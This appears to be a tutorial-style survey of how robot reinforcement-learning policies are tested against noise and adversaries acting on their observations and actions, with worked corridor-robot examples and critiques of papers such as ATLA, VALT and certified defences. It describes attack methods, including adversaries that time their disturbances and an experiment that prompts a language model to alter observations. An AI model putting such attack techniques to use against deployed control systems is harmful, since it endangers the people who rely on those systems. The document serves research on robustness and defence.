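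The strength of a disruption also depends on how many sensors or agents it affects. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on $m$ readings has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt m$, so disturbing fewer readings means less noise in total. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) defines semi-random noise, an intermediate case between random and adversarial noise, in which the adversary finds the smallest harmful perturbation within a randomly chosen subspace of $m$ dimensions. If the decision is linear, the adversary typically needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as it would if it could perturb all $d$ dimensions. With 3 dimensions out of 27, that is three times as large. This does not apply to deliberately chosen sensors, because a single one may be decisive, like the corridor robot's position sensor.

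Gu and colleagues tested partial disruption on a version of HalfCheetah in which two agents control three joints each. Noise on only some of the agents' states, actions or rewards reduced performance less than noise on all of them. We would expect this from the reduced noise alone, so the result is not evidence that one agent compensates for the other.

### When the disruption acts

Timing consists of the steps on which the disruption is active and how often its value changes. The table gives examples from Chen and colleagues, mostly for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

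| Timing | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per step | Draw a new value at every step | Sensor noise at 0.10 of each reading's spread |
| Interval | Act only at certain steps | A 60-newton push that lasts 12 steps, every 250 steps |
| Per episode | Draw a value at the start and hold it | A random sensor offset |
| Fixed | Use one value throughout | Motor strength ×0.8 |
| Ramped | Change the value gradually | Motor strength from ×1.0 to ×0.8 over 1,000 steps |
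| Periodic | Cycle through a range | Motor strength between ×0.8 and ×1.2, every 500 steps |

The last three all include ×0.8, but they differ in severity. Over 1,000 steps, the multiplier averages 0.8 for the fixed change, 0.9 for the ramp and 1.0 for the cycle.

How often a random value changes can matter more than its size. Suppose a robot crosses a large hall and estimates the distance it has covered by adding up one wheel reading per step. Each reading has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 centimetres. If the error is new at every step, positive and negative errors partly cancel, and after 100 steps the total error has a standard deviation of

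$$\sqrt{100} \times 0.1 = 1 \text{ cm}$$

If the robot has one error for the whole episode, nothing cancels:

$$100 \times 0.1 = 10 \text{ cm}$$

A single reading would not show which of the two tests it came from, but the total error is ten times as large in the second.

"Every ten steps" is ambiguous for the same reason. The tester could draw a new error every ten steps and hold it in between, or could disturb only one step in ten and leave the rest alone. Over $n$ steps with interval $k$, the standard deviations are

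$$\sigma\sqrt{nk} \;\text{ (held in between)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma\sqrt{n/k} \;\text{ (one step in } k\text{)}$$

In this example they are 3.2 and 0.32 centimetres. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018) reviews an early experiment by Kos and Song that found a difference in the same direction for adversarial errors in the video game Pong. Disturbing the image only at intervals had little effect, but recomputing the disturbance every tenth frame and reusing it in between was almost as effective as recomputing it for every frame. The Ant code in Robust-Gymnasium uses the weaker method, with normal readings between the disturbed ones.

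Adding up readings is an extreme case, because a robot that can also measure its true position will correct some of its errors. In some tasks, fresh noise may be worse than a held error. For example, a balancing robot might lean a little if its tilt sensor has a constant offset, but shake until it falls over if the error changes sign at every step.

Errors held constant through an episode also need more episodes to test. Over 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, noise drawn at every step is sampled 20,000 times, but an offset drawn once per episode is sampled only 20 times. Chen and colleagues run 20 episodes per condition and use the same evaluation seed for every policy. This makes comparisons between policies fairer, but a test with a per-episode offset then covers only 20 offsets, however many policies they train.

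The index in a formula can change the timing too. Gu and colleagues vary Ant's gravity during training according to

$$g = 14.715 + 4.905\,\sin(0.5\,i)$$

The index in the gravity formula is named $i_{\text{episode}}$ but described as the training step number. If $i$ counts episodes, gravity stays constant within each episode, and a policy with memory could adapt to it. If $i$ counts steps, gravity goes through a full cycle about every 13 steps. The noise is labeled "stochastic", although the formula contains nothing random. Gravity also never falls below Earth's normal 9.81, and its average is 50% higher than that, so the disruption combines a periodic change with a constant increase.

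### What a policy with memory can learn

A recurrent policy can use its memory to work out a held error if it has a reference point to compare its readings with. Suppose the corridor robot's position sensor reads one cell too high for a whole episode. If the robot drives left until a wall stops it, it should be in cell 1, but the sensor reads "2". It can then subtract 1 from every later reading. Without a wall or other reference point, it might be unable to tell the offset from a different true position.

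When the error is drawn anew at each step, knowing the last one does not help to predict the next. A policy with memory can still reduce the harm by averaging, since the average of $n$ readings of an unchanging quantity has a typical error $\sqrt n$ times smaller than that of a single reading. Averaging does not reduce a constant offset, because every reading is wrong by the same amount. A policy that has learned to average may therefore do well with per-step noise and badly with a constant offset.

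One of the training methods in Chen and colleagues gives the policy a history of 100 steps so that it can infer a persistent disruption. Such a policy needs time to do this, so it makes sense to report the return early and late in the episode separately. A ramp over 1,000 steps is harder for the policy to infer, because the disruption changes only a little within any 100 steps.

### An adversary that picks its moments

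An adversary can also choose when to act. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave it a budget of steps as well as a limit on each disturbance. Let $b_t$ be 1 if the adversary disturbs the observation at step $t$ and 0 if it does not. The observation is then

$$\tilde s_t = s_t + b_t\,\delta_t, \qquad \sum_t b_t \le \Gamma$$

where $\Gamma$ is the number of steps it may use. An episode of $L$ steps allows $2^L$ patterns of timing, far too many to try, so Lin and colleagues used a simple rule. They measured how strongly the policy prefers its favourite action to its least favourite one,

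$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s_t) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s_t)$$

and disturbed the observation only when $c$ reached a threshold. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, then $c = 0.85$ and the choice probably matters. With 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, $c$ is only 0.01. In Pong, the preference was weak while the ball was far from the paddle, and a disturbance then had no effect on the score. It became strong as the ball approached, and a disturbance at that point made the agent miss. In five Atari games, this adversary reduced the reward as much as one that acted at every step, while acting a quarter as often.

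The best timing depends on the adversary's aim. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes attackers who want to avoid detection and use nearly the opposite rule, acting when the policy's estimated values for its actions are close together. Acting more often isn't always more harmful. Qiaoben and colleagues describe a small grid world where the best and worst routes share a cell and both go right from it, so an adversary that has to change the action at every step will push the agent off the worst route.

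### Frequency and strength on Ant

Gu and colleagues tested the timing and strength of disruptions on Ant, using policies trained with PPO. When they disturbed the actions every 50 steps, the return fell further as the strength rose from 0.01 to 0.05 and then 0.1. They also disturbed the observations at a strength of 0.15, and the return fell further when the disturbances came every 50 steps rather than every 100.

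The second comparison changes the amount of disruption as well as its frequency. In an episode of 1,000 steps, an interval of 50 gives 20 disturbed steps and an interval of 100 gives 10. If the errors simply add up, noise of 0.15 every 50 steps produces the same total spread as noise of 0.21 every 100 steps. Comparing those two settings would better isolate the effect of frequency.

The drop at the smallest strength in the first comparison is also puzzling. Ant's motor commands range from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.01 in one command out of 50 is tiny. The drop could easily be a difference between training runs, because Gu and colleagues used three random seeds for single-agent experiments, and results in reinforcement learning can vary a lot between seeds. The general trend, that more disruption does more harm, is much easier to believe.

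They also used a large language model as an adversary. Their program sends the model the current observation, the current reward and the previous reward, and prompts it to alter the observation slightly if the reward has risen. The agent then receives the altered observation. The model does not get the policy's weights, so it has much less information than the adversaries of Qiaoben and colleagues. The return fell further when the model acted every 100 steps than every 500, and the model did more harm than uniform noise on [0.2, 0.8].

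That last comparison is weaker evidence for the model's skill than it seems. Uniform noise on [0.2, 0.8] has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.17, so it is mostly a constant push in one direction. The mean accounts for 89% of its average squared size ($0.25$ out of $0.28$). The model could choose a different change for each reading. The prompt specifies that the model's noise should stay between 0.2 and 0.8, but the published code does not check this. The model may therefore have done more harm either by choosing better errors or by making larger ones. A fairer test would enforce the same limit on both and include random noise with a mean of zero, a constant offset of 0.5 and an adversary that uses the policy's weights.

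### Writing the test down

Chen and colleagues describe each disruption with a tuple of seven fields: source, factor, mode, magnitude, resampling rule, an optional schedule and a seed. The source is what we call the stage, and the factor is the quantity that changes. Here is the tuple for their push on Hopper, with an example seed added.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Transition dynamics |
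| Factor | Force on the robot's torso |
| Mode | Specified size, random direction (Chen and colleagues label it "non-stationary") |
| Magnitude | 60 newtons |
| Resampling rule | New random sign for each push |
| Schedule | Active for 12 steps in every 250 |
| Seed | 7 |

One step lasts 8 milliseconds, so the robot gets a push of about a tenth of a second every two seconds. Without the resampling rule, another tester might draw the sign once and push the robot in the same direction for the whole episode, and a policy with memory could learn to expect that direction. The seed lets the tester give every policy the same sequence of pushes.

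For an adversarial test, the tester should also record what information the adversary had and how long it searched, because the tuple includes neither. The tuple also omits whether the disruption was active during training, testing or both.

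## Testing a policy on disrupted observations

Suppose the corridor robot's position sensor can be wrong by one cell in either direction. The dock is in cell 4, so the robot stops when the sensor reads "4". If an adversary reports "4" whenever the robot is in cell 3 or cell 5, the robot stops one cell short and waits there until the episode ends. Its return is −50 from every starting cell, although the floor and the motors work normally.

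*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) calls a problem of this kind a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. It is an ordinary MDP in which each state $s$ also has a set $B(s)$ of readings that the adversary may substitute for the true one. For the robot, $B(3) = \{2, 3, 4\}$. The adversary is a function $\nu$ that picks a reading $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$. The policy acts on $\nu(s)$, but the environment transitions from the true state $s$.

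For a fixed policy $\pi$, the value under the worst adversary satisfies

$$\tilde V^\pi(s) = \min_{\tilde s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde s)\Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde V^\pi(s') \Big]$$

This is the Bellman equation with a minimum over readings in front. In cell 3, the robot drives right if it reads "2" or "3", which is worth $-1 + 0.1\,\tilde V(3)$, and stops if it reads "4", which is worth $-1 + \tilde V(3)$. Since $\tilde V(3)$ is negative, "4" is the worst reading. Zhang and colleagues prove that when $\gamma < 1$, repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the worst-case value, so one can solve small problems exactly.

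### The worst adversary solves an ordinary decision problem

From the adversary's side, a frozen policy is just part of the environment. The adversary observes the true state, its "action" is the false reading $\tilde s$, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The next state then follows

$$\hat P(s' \mid s, \tilde s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde s)\, P(s' \mid s,a)$$

A large penalty for readings outside $B(s)$ keeps the adversary within its limits. The adversary's problem is then an ordinary MDP, so under the usual conditions a worst-case adversary exists that needs neither randomness nor memory. A tester can look for it with any standard learning algorithm.

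In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary with PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns from fresh experience and then discards it. The adversary doesn't need the policy's weights, but it must train against the policy for many episodes. On HalfCheetah, an undefended policy scored 7,117 without disruption, 489 under the strongest earlier attack and −660 under the learned adversary, which made the robot run backwards.

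### Why there may be no best policy

In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best from every state at once. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that this fails under a worst-case observation adversary, using an example with three states and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "move" takes it from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, or from 3 to 1. The agent earns 1 for moving out of state 1 and for staying in state 2 or 3, and otherwise nothing. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may report any state as any other. (The list of transitions in the paper's appendix contradicts its list of rewards. The rule given here reproduces its values.)

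| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in 1, stay in 2 and 3, accurate sensor | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy, worst adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, worst adversary | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move, worst adversary | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Stay or move with equal probability, worst adversary | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The adversary reports "2" in state 1 and "1" in the other two states, so the policy that is best with an accurate sensor always takes the wrong action and gets no reward. The same happens to any deterministic policy that stays on one reading and moves on another. The only other deterministic policies are "always stay" and "always move", and each does worse than the random policy in at least one state.

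Randomizing does not produce a best policy either. A best policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, as "always stay" does, so it could never move in those states. The adversary can show it any reading there, so it would have to stay on every reading. It would then earn 0 from state 1, where the random policy earns 50.

An agent that stays with probability 0.9 on every reading does better than the equal mixture, scoring about 61, 66 and 63 from the three starting states. If episodes start in each state equally often, "always stay" beats this agent, with an average of 67 against 63. If they all start in state 1, "always stay" gets 0 and does worse. The ranking of two policies under attack can depend on where episodes start, so a test report should give the distribution of starting states.

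### What memory adds

Zhang and colleagues' result applies to policies that act only on the latest reading. In the same example, an agent that remembers its last reward can ignore the sensor. It stays for one step. If it earns nothing, it must have been in state 1, so it moves once and stays from then on. This strategy earns 99 from state 1 and 100 from the others whatever the adversary reports, provided the agent receives its true rewards while it runs.

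Memory also helps against an adversary that follows a fixed rule. If the probability $\nu(\tilde s \mid s)$ of each false reading never changes, it is an observation function, and the agent faces a POMDP. Zhang and colleagues proved this in 2021 and contrasted it with adversaries that push the robot or change its dynamics. If one of those adversaries follows a fixed rule, the agent still sees the true state and faces an ordinary MDP.

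They illustrated the point in a grid world with a goal and several traps, where the adversary could report any neighbouring cell. The adversary repeatedly led the original policy into a trap, even though that policy was an exact table rather than a neural network. A POMDP solver then found a controller with eight memory states that got almost the full reward against the same adversary. A controller built for one adversary may still fail against another.

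### Penalizing changes of action between nearby observations

An observation error does harm only if it changes what the policy does. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 defence therefore trains the policy to act alike on nearby observations. It rests on a bound that uses *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$\max_s \big[V^\pi(s) - \tilde V^\pi(s)\big] \;\le\; \alpha \,\max_s \max_{\tilde s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|r|$$

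The bound explains the choice of penalty, but it is too loose to certify much. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802. No policy can lose more than 100 with these values, so the bound is uninformative once the distance exceeds about 0.005.

Training adds three steps to the usual update:

1. For each state in the latest batch, search $B(s)$ for the reading that changes the action distribution most.
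2. Measure that change. For PPO this is the squared difference between the two average actions, scaled by the policy's own randomness.
3. Add the result to the training loss, multiplied by a coefficient $\kappa$.

The search cannot follow the gradient from the true reading, because the difference and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues either add noise to the search or compute an upper bound on the network's output over all of $B(s)$. Both methods require more computation per update.

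On Hopper, where each normalized reading could be off by up to 0.075, the return under the strongest of five attacks rose from 733 for plain PPO to 1,403. On Humanoid, a simulated person with 376 readings, the return under the strongest attack rose from 884 to 6,074. The return without disruption also improved, from 5,271 to 6,624.

The penalty does not change which route the policy prefers. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a valley with a short, narrow bridge and a long, wide one. The wide bridge is the better choice in fog, but a policy can respond smoothly to every reading and still take the narrow one. The grid-world agent had a similar weakness.

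### Training against a learned adversary

An alternative is to disrupt the observations during training, but early attempts went badly. When Zhang and colleagues disrupted the observations in half of the training steps on Hopper in their 2020 tests, the policy scored 174 even with accurate sensors, compared with 3,168 for plain PPO. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an adversary that is too strong can make the task unsolvable, leaving the agent with nothing to learn from, while one that is too weak produces little robustness.

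The 2021 method, *alternating training with learned adversaries* (ATLA), improves the agent and the adversary together. The agent trains for a round against a frozen adversary, then the adversary trains for a round against the frozen agent, and so on. The agent learns from the false readings instead of the true states. Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to give the agent a memory.

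They trained 21 agents for each setting, attacked all of them and reported the one with median robustness. Each cell in the table gives the return without disruption, then the lowest return across six types of attack. Walker2d is a two-legged robot.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
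| Smoothing penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Memory alone helped little, presumably because an agent trained with accurate sensors doesn't learn to discount their readings. ATLA without memory did worse under attack than the smoothing penalty on all four tasks. According to the paper's text, it did better on Hopper and Walker2d, but the paper's own table shows the reverse. ATLA with memory did best on all four tasks, which supports the paper's claim that a policy can fail either because its network is fragile or because its plan is.

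ATLA's main drawback is that it needs about twice as many steps as PPO, for a total of 20 million on Ant, because the adversary needs its own episodes. It also prepares the agent only for adversaries similar to those it trained against.

Nakanishi and colleagues removed the adversary's separate training. The adversary's value is the agent's value with the sign reversed, so the agent's own estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return after each action already shows which readings would hurt. The most harmful one is

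$$\arg\min_{\tilde s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde s)\, Q(s,a)$$

Their method, VALT, mixes this reading with milder ones. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an *off-policy* algorithm, meaning it can reuse old experience. On HalfCheetah, VALT needed 1 million steps where ATLA needed 10 million. The better of VALT's two versions scored 4,647 under the worst of eight attacks, compared with 3,504 for ATLA.

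The results on other tasks are less clear. On Ant, PPO with a smoothing penalty kept 3,196 and the better version of VALT kept 2,757, although VALT used less than a third as many steps. On Walker2d, SAC with a smoothing penalty did best, at 5,180. On Hopper, undefended SAC kept 2,979, more than any version of PPO, defended or not. The learning algorithm can matter more than the defence, so a fair test compares each defence with an undefended policy trained with the same algorithm.

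Too much disruption in training remains a problem. On Ant, one version of VALT failed when every observation it received while gathering experience was adversarial. Nakanishi and colleagues found that an even mix of true and disrupted observations generally worked well.

### Inferring the true state

An agent with a memory can also try to work out the true state. Suppose the corridor robot knows that it starts in cell 1, and it drives right once. It is now in cell 2 with probability 0.9 and in cell 1 with probability 0.1. If the sensor reads "3" and can be wrong by at most one cell, the robot cannot be in cell 1, so it must be in cell 2. The robot can conclude this without knowing how the adversary picks the readings.

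If the sensor reads "2", the agent could be in cell 1 or cell 2, and the probability of each depends on the adversary's rule. An adversary that always reports one cell too high would produce "2" only from cell 1, while an accurate sensor would produce it only from cell 2. The agent therefore has to assume something about the adversary, and a wrong assumption can do more harm than trusting the reading.

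Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, assume that the adversary picks readings that change the policy's action a lot. Their simpler method, A2B, considers the states near an observation $\tilde s$ and gives each a probability proportional to

$$\exp\big( D_{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\Vert\, \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s)) \big)$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much the two action distributions differ. If there are two candidate states with divergences of 0 and 2, they get probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. A second method, A3B, also asks whether the adversary could have done better. If the observation changes the action by 0.2 from some candidate state, but another reading would have changed it by 2, the adversary would probably have sent the other reading, so A3B gives that candidate a low score.

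The training objective then penalizes the *adversarial counterfactual error*, which is the difference between the return the agent could expect if its observation were correct and the return it can expect given its belief. In the bridge example, the middle of the narrow bridge looks safe if the reading is correct, but the belief also includes nearby positions over the edge, so the penalty favours the wide bridge.

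The belief is used only during training. In the main experiments, the finished policy still acts on its latest observation. The belief is also computed from that observation alone, without the previous state or the dynamics that let the corridor robot rule out cell 1. It treats every observation as a likely attack, since the observed state has a divergence of zero and so never gets more weight than any other candidate. A coefficient in the training objective balances the penalty against the ordinary return.

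Belaire and colleagues tested the policies against PA-AD, a learned adversary that first picks a harmful change of action and then looks for a reading that causes it. A3B scored 4,478 on HalfCheetah and 4,931 on Walker2d, compared with −388 and 427 for PPO. Without disruption, A3B scored 5,538 on HalfCheetah, slightly less than PPO's 5,794. Another method, Protected, did better on Walker2d, with 5,803, but it first needs about 800 complete episodes against the adversary to choose among its policies. Without those episodes, it scored 4,480. Such a trial period would be unsafe for a self-driving car, which could crash during it.

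These scores are not comparable with those of Nakanishi and colleagues. Both teams tested WocaR, an earlier defence that estimates worst-case values during training, against PA-AD on HalfCheetah. WocaR scored 4,148 in Belaire and colleagues' test, but 2,643 and 1,566 against the two versions of the adversary that Nakanishi and colleagues trained. Differences in the adversaries' strength probably explain much of the gap.

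### What a certificate guarantees

A *certificate* is a proof that no disturbance within a stated limit can do more than a stated amount of harm. The simplest kind covers single actions. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 method can prove that changing each pixel of a given game image by up to 1/255 would not alter the chosen action. For their best Atari agents, it certified every action in Pong and Freeway, 98% in BankHeist and 48% in RoadRunner. If every action in an episode is certified, an adversary within that limit cannot change the episode. But if even one action is uncertified, the adversary may be able to change it and send the agent to states that the certificates along the original path do not cover.

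A certificate for the whole return usually relies on *randomized smoothing*, in which the agent deliberately adds Gaussian noise to its observations. If the noise is large compared with the adversary's change, the disrupted and undisrupted inputs have similar distributions, so the returns must be similar too. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, use the fact that a shift of size $\epsilon$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ gives a total variation distance of at most

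$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When $\epsilon = \sigma$, this is 0.38. If returns lie between 0 and 100 and the noisy policy averages 90, no such shift can push the average below 52. When $\epsilon = 2\sigma$, the guarantee falls to 22. Li and colleagues can get tighter bounds by using the whole distribution of sampled returns.

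The guarantee applies to the noisy policy, so the agent has to keep adding noise after deployment. Li and colleagues also assume that the adversary disturbs only the first observation, and their limit covers the whole episode rather than each step. In the Ant tests above, the adversary could move each of 111 readings by 0.15 at every step. Over 1,000 steps, that is a total Euclidean length of $0.15\sqrt{111{,}000} \approx 50$, whereas Li and colleagues certify limits below 1 on simpler tasks such as Lunar Lander. The units differ between tasks, but a gap this large suggests that these certificates are far from covering the attacks researchers use in experiments.

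*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) starts from the total-variation bound above. It bounds the policy's sensitivity by the product of the sizes of the network's weight matrices. Pruning sets some weights to zero, which never makes a matrix larger by the paper's measure, so it can tighten the bound but never loosen it.

This does not prove the claim in the paper's title, because the true loss can rise while its upper bound falls. Suppose a network passes one reading $s$ through two units, which compute $5s$ and $4s$, and outputs their difference, $s$. An error of 0.1 in the reading changes the output by 0.1. If we prune the connection from the second unit, the output becomes $5s$, so the same error changes it by 0.5. Yet Pedley and colleagues' bound on the sensitivity falls from 9.1 to 6.4.

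Their experiments do show benefits from moderate pruning. Under attack, pruned networks performed 1.1 to 1.6 times as well as an unpruned network with a smoothing penalty. The best balance between performance with and without attacks came from removing roughly 30–50% of the weights on Hopper and Walker2d and 50–70% on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, robustness collapsed beyond 50%. The gains were also small and inconsistent against attacks guided by the policy's value estimates.

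### When a policy needs to be sensitive

A policy that takes the same action on every reading is unaffected by observation errors, but it is rarely useful. Suppose we require the corridor robot to take the same action on any two readings that differ by one cell. Then "1" must match "2", "2" must match "3", and so on, so all five readings get the same action. A robot that always drives right never docks from cell 5. One that picks left or right at random on every reading eventually docks from either side, but its return from cell 1 drops from −3.33 to about −13.

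The adversary can make the sensor read "4" in either cell 3 or cell 5, so the robot can do much better by choosing left or right at random on "4", while still driving right on "1", "2" and "3" and left on "5". Its worst-case return from cell 1 is then −5.56. With an accurate sensor it loses nothing, because the episode ends before it acts on "4". A strong smoothing penalty would discourage this policy, since its action changes from right on "3" to left on "5".

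The experiments show the same loss of undisrupted return, though not on every task. In the 2021 table, smoothing cut the undisrupted return on HalfCheetah from 7,117 to 3,632. On Hopper, the largest penalty that Zhang and colleagues tried cut it to 1,436. In Nakanishi and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah without disruption, plain SAC scored 10,985 and the two versions of VALT scored about 6,000. On Humanoid, however, smoothing helped even without an adversary. Li and colleagues similarly found that training agents to avoid variable returns raised the certified bound up to a point, but too much caution lowered it again.

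How much sensitivity to give up depends on how large the sensor's error can be. If the error never exceeds half a cell, the robot can round the reading and needs no other defence. Training it for errors of a full cell would then reduce performance without any benefit. It therefore makes sense to measure the sensor's error before choosing $B(s)$, rather than copy the limits from a benchmark.

A tester who records only the return can also mistake a harmful attack for an improvement. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, studied agents that must keep a separate safety cost, such as the number of collisions, below a threshold. Any policy that gets more reward than the best safe one must exceed this threshold. Liu and colleagues therefore built an adversary that raises the reward, for example by making a vehicle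 reach its goal faster but less safely. This adversary was very effective at causing safety violations.

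## Testing a policy on disrupted actions

Suppose the corridor robot's sensor always gives the true cell, but on one step in ten, on average, an adversary takes control of the motors. The agent chooses "right" in cell 3, but the adversary drives the robot left into cell 2. At the next step the sensor reads "2", so the agent chooses "right" again. The adversary has delayed the robot, but the agent still knows which cell the robot is in.

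### Replacing an action or mixing into it

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, proposed two models of disrupted actions. In the *probabilistic* model, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\bar\pi$ the adversary's, the executed action follows

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\bar\pi(a \mid s)$$

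Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give the Bellman equation for tasks with a fixed number of steps. With a discount factor instead, the value under the worst adversary satisfies

$$V^\pi(s) = (1-\alpha)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha \min_b Q^\pi(s,b)$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')$$

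Replacing the average over the agent's actions with a maximum gives the equation for the best policy. For the corridor robot with $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary's most harmful action is "left". The robot then moves right with probability 0.81, left with probability 0.09 and otherwise stays put. The value of cell 1 falls from −3.33 to −3.99.

The *mixed* model applies to continuous commands, such as motor torques. (Tessler and colleagues call it "noisy", although an adversary picks the added part.) The executed command at every step is

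$$\tilde a = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,b$$

where $a$ is the agent's command and $b$ the adversary's. If both lie between −1 and 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$, a command of 1 comes out between 0.8 and 1.0, and a command of 0 between −0.1 and 0.1. The worst-case value is

$$V^\pi(s) = \min_b \; \mathbb E_{a \sim \pi}\big[\,Q^\pi\big(s,\,(1-\alpha)a + \alpha b\big)\big]$$

Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic model to a sudden push and the mixed model to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a heavier robot.

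They prove that a deterministic policy is always among the best in the probabilistic model, but that the best policy in the mixed model may have to be random. In the probabilistic model, only one of the two actions reaches the motors, so the agent's best choice at a given step does not depend on the adversary's. In the mixed model it can, because the motors receive a mix of both actions. Suppose the reward for a single step is the absolute value of the executed command, so that driving fast in either direction is equally good. If the agent always commands 1, the adversary plays −1 and the reward is 0.8. If the agent picks 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average reward is 0.9 whatever the adversary plays.

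That advantage disappears if the adversary sees the agent's sampled command before acting, as in the attack model of *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A test of a random policy therefore needs to specify whether the adversary knows only the policy's probabilities or also the sampled command.

Tessler and colleagues trained an agent and an adversary together using DDPG, an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy for continuous commands. In most tasks, both models produced better policies than plain DDPG, even without disruption. On InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a pole, the probabilistic model did worse than plain DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been too strong for the agent to learn to balance, or that settings tuned on Hopper did not suit the task. The tests replaced actions at random and changed the robots'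 masses, so they do not measure worst-case performance.

### Why it helps to see the true state

Zhang and colleagues' problem had no best policy because false readings forced the agent to act the same way in different states. When the adversary disrupts only the actions, the agent can choose separately in each state. One can therefore work backwards from the last step, finding the best choice in every state. In the probabilistic model, this requires computing one maximum and one minimum per state. In the mixed model, each state is a small game between the agent and the adversary, which is harder to solve, but under standard conditions one policy is still best from every state.

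Learning is also efficient in the probabilistic model. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that trains in a simulator and plays the adversary's action itself with probability $\alpha$. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, it needs on the order of $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes to get within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case return, when $\epsilon$ is small. Up to logarithmic factors, this is the minimum for an ordinary MDP, so robustness adds almost nothing to the number of episodes needed.

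Seeing the true state does not help a policy once a disrupted action has caused a failure it cannot undo. A walking robot that has fallen over cannot correct its last step, so a robust policy also has to avoid states where one bad action would cause such a failure.

### Adversary-aware policy optimization

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, train for the worst case without training an adversary. In their model the executed command is $a + \delta$, and no component of $\delta$ may exceed $\epsilon$. They learn a second value estimate, $Q_{\text{adv}}$, which assumes that the worst disruption will occur at every later step:

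$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb E_{a' \sim \pi}\, Q_{\text{adv}}(s', a' + \delta)\Big]$$

The version for deterministic policies builds on TD3, a successor to DDPG, and adds three steps to each round of training:

1. At the next state, search for the $\delta$ that lowers $Q_{\text{adv}}$ most, by following its gradient for 15 to 20 small steps. (The formula in the appendix has a plus sign where minimizing needs a minus.)
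2. Move $Q_{\text{adv}}$ towards the reward plus the discounted value at that $\delta$.
3. Change the policy to raise a weighted average of the ordinary $Q$ and $Q_{\text{adv}}$, with weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

The gradients of the two estimates sometimes conflict. When they do, the algorithm removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. Without this correction, the return on Ant under the strongest attack fell from 2,853 to 2,127.

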